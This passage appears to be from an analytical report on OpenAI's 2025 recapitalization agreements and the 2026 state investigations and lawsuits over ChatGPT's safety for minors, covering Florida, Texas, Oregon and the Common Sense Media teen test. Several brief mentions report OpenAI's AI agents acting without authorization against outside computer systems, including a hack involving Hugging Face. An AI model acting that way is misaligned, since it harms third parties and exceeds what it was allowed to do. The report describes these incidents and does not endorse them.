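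The committee may not have enough staff for that. Its members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." Under paragraph 13, the company must supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the most likely reason is that the nonprofit's directors, nearly all of whom are also directors of the company that would have to pay, never insisted on more.

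The agreement required the nonprofit to have a second director who does not also sit on the company's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain's September report noted that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, called this the "bare minimum" because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That count is right, but OpenAI kept this promise, and it chose someone who knows AI safety, which the nonprofit is supposed to oversee.

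OpenAI also promised that most of the for-profit company's directors would be independent. This promise is easier to meet formally because the company's board decides who qualifies. Before Christiano joined, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. All six also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI's clearest potential breach is its failure to publish an annual report. The for-profit company must report on its progress toward the mission "at least annually." Counting from the recapitalization, the first report was due in late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. It could argue that the agreement sets no date for the first report. OpenAI did publish an update on the nonprofit's grants, announcing plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, but this is no substitute because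 it covers the nonprofit's giving rather than the company's conduct. OpenAI has therefore given the public no account under the agreement of how it protects minors. The agreement does not specifically require such an account, and none of the eight topics that Not For Private Gain wants in the report is about children.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "partially compliant" with the promise on teenagers. It credits OpenAI for the parental controls and the teen version of ChatGPT, but marks it down for a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general and criticism from child-safety experts. Paragraph 12 requires OpenAI to keep taking measures, which it has done, but does not require the measures to work. The rating is therefore too harsh as a measure of compliance. Whether the measures work is a more important question, and the rating may be too kind to the product.

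In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta's office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information." *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had engaged constructively with the office. The subpoenas are separate from the quarterly meetings, but Bonta's staff would have had less need for them if they had learned what they wanted to know about OpenAI's operations at the meetings.

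### The dispute over the deal

Both attorneys general presented the agreements as a victory for safety. California Attorney General Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security." OpenAI had already told Bonta, in a May 2025 letter defending its plan, that its charitable mission "has remained its North Star" (OpenAI, 2025). When the deal closed, Taylor stressed that the nonprofit was still in control and now had "a direct path to major resources."

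Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. Kolter's testimony has since provided some evidence of control, but it is limited to two delays with unknown causes. Weissman also compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests, and Taylor's description of it as a grantmaking organization gives that comparison some support.

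Obsolete made a more basic objection, that the law allowed the restructuring only if it would advance the mission better than the existing structure. On this view, two elected officials made a political choice to spare a powerful company. But the legal test was probably less strict, because under *Oberly v. Kirby*, Jennings would have had to show a serious threat to the mission or an unfair deal. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the result was better than he had expected, partly because the nonprofit's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

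The deal is harder to defend on children's safety. Bonta and Jennings kept their other powers, but they gave up the chance to set conditions while OpenAI still needed their consent. Their authority over charities was a poor basis for dictating the details of parental controls, but a much better one for requiring the nonprofit's directors to commission independent tests each year of how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in distress, and to publish the results.

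## The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

Once the recapitalization closed, the attorneys general could no longer delay it. They turned to consumer protection law, which is slower but available to every state. By mid-November 2026, at least 11 states had used it to sue OpenAI over harm to young people and other users.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

In December 2025, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked for outside audits and a system for reporting harmful responses, with commitments due by mid-January 2026. These requests were more specific than those in the August letter, but companies could still legally ignore them.

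A company cannot ignore an investigative subpoena. If it refuses to hand over documents, the attorney general can ask a judge to order it to, and the company can ask the judge to narrow the demand. In the summer of 2026, after a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI to demand that it stop the tests behind a hacking incident, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

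The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined "document" in its subpoena to include drafts and every version that differs from the others. Alabama was investigating a security failure, but the same definition would be useful in a child safety case. A draft safety claim with an engineer's objection in the margin could be much better evidence of what OpenAI knew than the published version.

Only a lawsuit can lead to penalties or a court order to change the product. It also lets the company demand evidence from the state. Attorneys general do not have to take the steps in order, and Florida sued before the largest coalition sent its subpoena.

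| Date | Who acted | Step | Main demand or claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Group of attorneys general | Letter | Audits and reporting of harmful responses |
| June 1, 2026 | Florida | Lawsuit | Penalties, damages and court orders |
| June 12, 2026 | Coalition reported at 42, through New York | Subpoena | Records, including on the treatment of minors |
| October 14, 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Eight lawsuits | False safety claims and misuse of children's data |
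| October 23, 2026 | Texas | Lawsuit | A ban on ChatGPT for minors, and penalties |
| November 17, 2026 | Oregon | Lawsuit | At least $2.035 billion, penalties and safeguards |

New York's attorney general served the June subpoena for the coalition. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) lists the subpoena's subjects as advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, deep-learning models and internal policies. The engagement records could matter as much for children as the records on minors. For example, if OpenAI measured how a warmer chatbot affected the length of teenagers' conversations, the states could learn whether it had weighed that effect against the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations.

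OpenAI said it took the concerns "seriously" and would "engage constructively." Days earlier, it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation of $852 billion. A company selling shares to the public has to warn investors about serious legal risks, so the investigation could harm OpenAI before anyone sued. But the attorneys general had much less leverage than Bonta and Jennings had in 2025, because OpenAI did not need their consent to go public.

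### Florida's suit

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI's ChatGPT had advised a gunman who killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in 2025. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that on June 1 Uthmeier filed a civil suit against the company and Altman, which he called the first by any state.

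Florida's complaint is 83 pages long and opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The words "Not so" are the entire first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), in reply to that page.

Uthmeier brought ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraud, public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole) and strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product responsible even if it was careful. He asked for damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was a general-purpose tool and that it had repeatedly encouraged the two suspected gunmen in the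 complaint to seek help from people, including mental health professionals.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court for an injunction barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. To obey a ban on minors, OpenAI would probably have to check the age of every user in Florida.

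### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual chats. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive safety alerts, but linking is still optional.

Common Sense Media published a test of the new version in October. Its researchers sent 201 prompts that they thought called for a crisis response, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account. According to *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026), ChatGPT encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of cases. It offered a crisis or medical resource in 74% and named a crisis hotline in 23%.

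The hotline figure is probably the least important, although it sounds the worst, because a girl who asks how to hide skipped meals may need a doctor more than a hotline. The lack of any offer of professional help in about a quarter of the replies is more worrying. These accounts should have had the most protection, because OpenAI knew the stated age and had a parent to contact. The researchers chose the prompts, so the test does not measure how often real teenagers get such replies.

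The alerts to parents were inconsistent. Accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics produced some alerts, but more than a dozen new accounts at first produced none. OpenAI may have a sensible reason to wait for a pattern, since parents who receive many false alarms will stop reading them, but waiting could miss a teenager who opens an account because he is in a crisis that day.

The researchers also tested accounts registered to adults, which did not reliably switch to the teen protections even when the tester told ChatGPT that she was 13. This finding should trouble OpenAI's lawyers most, because the company will struggle to claim it did not know a user's age when the user had typed it into the chat.

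Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the states' suits that month by pointing to the company's existing parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. He said the company would keep working with experts to add more.

### The October suits

The eight states that sued on October 14 used the same lawyers and long identical passages, but each filed in its own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, many of them made to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Separate suits are expensive for OpenAI because cases from different states' courts cannot be merged, and a win in Idaho would not bind a judge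 in Iowa.

Arizona alleged that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states called the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app part of a façade of safety. They also complained about bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests its agents. The range of complaints may help the states in settlement talks, but it is less clearly good for children, because a court could order OpenAI to control its agents better without requiring changes to the teen version.

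All of the incidents in these eight suits may date from before August, as Fortune noted. That would not free OpenAI from penalties or damages for its earlier conduct, and under the rules of evidence a state generally cannot use a later improvement to prove that the old product was defective. The August release matters more to the court orders the states want, because a judge asked to order new safeguards will want to know what is wrong with the product now, and OpenAI can say that it has already fixed the earlier problems. The states replied that the current version may be no less dangerous, and their best evidence for this is Common Sense Media's test.

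Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23 in Collin County. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, relied on the state's deceptive practices law and its statute protecting children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports that he wanted a ban on ChatGPT for Texas minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation.

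Paxton was then running for the US Senate with money from OpenAI's rival Elon Musk, as Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. He filed the suit 11 days before the election, and Texas had not signed the August 2025 letter. These facts don't make his claims wrong, but they are a reason to treat the Texas suit as weaker evidence of what attorneys general think as a group than the suits from Arizona and Oregon, whose Democratic attorneys general made much the same case as their Republican colleagues.

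### Oregon's case

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued on November 17, about three months after ChatGPT for Teens came out, so he could challenge the new version directly. His 53-page complaint relies on Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act and shows how the states' theory works.

Rayfield first alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for children and claimed that ChatGPT for Teens had closed the remaining gaps. The wording will matter because courts tend to treat a phrase like "top priority," which OpenAI has used about keeping communities safe, as a boast that nobody can test. But a state can disprove a factual claim, such as a statement that parents will get an alert when their child is in danger.

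Rayfield then has to show that the claims were misleading. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state says that teenagers can easily bypass the new safeguards and that parents received no alert when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The state also says that OpenAI requires a parent's consent for users under 18 but often fails to confirm it. The strongest evidence in the case comes from the Common Sense Media test. OpenAI can reply that it never promised an alert for every such question, so the exact wording of its promise matters.

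The third claim, as Rayfield put it in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), is that "OpenAI knows that ChatGPT is harming children." To show a willful violation under the Oregon statute, he has to prove only that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations will help him, and so will the October test if OpenAI left its marketing unchanged after reading it.

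The weakest part of Oregon's case is the evidence of harm in the state. Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, which arose from cases across the country. He can still ask for an injunction, because a state does not usually have to wait until a child is harmed to stop a misleading claim. But he also wants at least $2.035 billion in damages, and for that he will need to connect losses in Oregon to what OpenAI said or did there.

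That figure is the minimum the state is claiming in damages, and civil penalties would be added to it. OPB describes the money as compensation for Oregonians, while Megaw reports that the state says it has suffered financial harm itself. The state says ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in Oregon. If there were 500,000, the claim would be about $4,000 per user, including adults who never had a problem.

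The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 for each willful violation. If the court treats a misleading web page as one violation, the maximum is $25,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counts each parent who relied on the page, 10,000 parents would raise the maximum to $250 million. The same uncertainty affects Florida and Texas, where the cap is $10,000 per violation.

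In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Oregon, with a little over 1% of the US population, is asking OpenAI for more than a tenth of that amount. Rayfield's demand looks like an opening position. The orders he wants are more likely than the money to affect a teenager's life. They include stronger age checks, clearer warnings about emotional dependence and self-harm, and parental controls and alerts that work as OpenAI advertised.

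### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI has set out several of its legal defenses in private lawsuits in federal court over the Florida State University shooting. It will probably raise versions of them against the states.

On causation, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a "product", as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The argument that ChatGPT is not a product threatens Florida's strict liability count, which requires a defective product. It does little to answer a deception claim, since a company can also mislead customers about a service.

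The causation defense is stronger when a stranger commits a murder than when a child in distress asks ChatGPT about suicide and it answers badly. Even then, OpenAI could argue that many things contribute to a suicide. The defense would matter most to the claims for damages. A state seeking penalties or an injunction can usually rely on the misleading statement itself.

OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense. In one of the shooting cases, a victim's widow has answered that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025, early in the suit over the 14-year-old Character.AI user, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. That ruling does not bind state courts. The deception theory largely avoids the free speech problem because it targets OpenAI's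 advertising, and the Constitution does not protect false advertising. Free speech would become a serious obstacle if a state asked a judge to dictate what ChatGPT may tell a 16-year-old about sex or drugs.

Federal law offers two more possible defenses. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. It applies poorly to ChatGPT, which composes its own replies, and even less well to OpenAI's marketing claims. The other defense, preemption, requires a federal law that conflicts with state law and therefore overrides it. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Even a moratorium might not cover consumer protection statutes, because they apply to every business.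 The claims about children's data are more vulnerable to preemption because a federal law already regulates what companies collect online from children under 13.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of these defenses in a state's suit against OpenAI. In the oldest case, Florida's, the two sides were still arguing in the summer over where it should be heard, with OpenAI trying to keep it away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

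### California and Delaware

In late 2026, California and Delaware, the two states that had let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead, were also pursuing the company over security rather than child safety. California's November 16 lawsuit and a Delaware subpoena concern incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents acted without authorization against outside computer systems.

The California agreement does not bar other litigation, so Bonta could sue without first proving a breach of it. It is unclear whether either state belongs to the coalition behind the June subpoena.

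Both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, so these cases will continue into new terms that begin in January 2027. Neither state appears to have sued OpenAI over harm to children.
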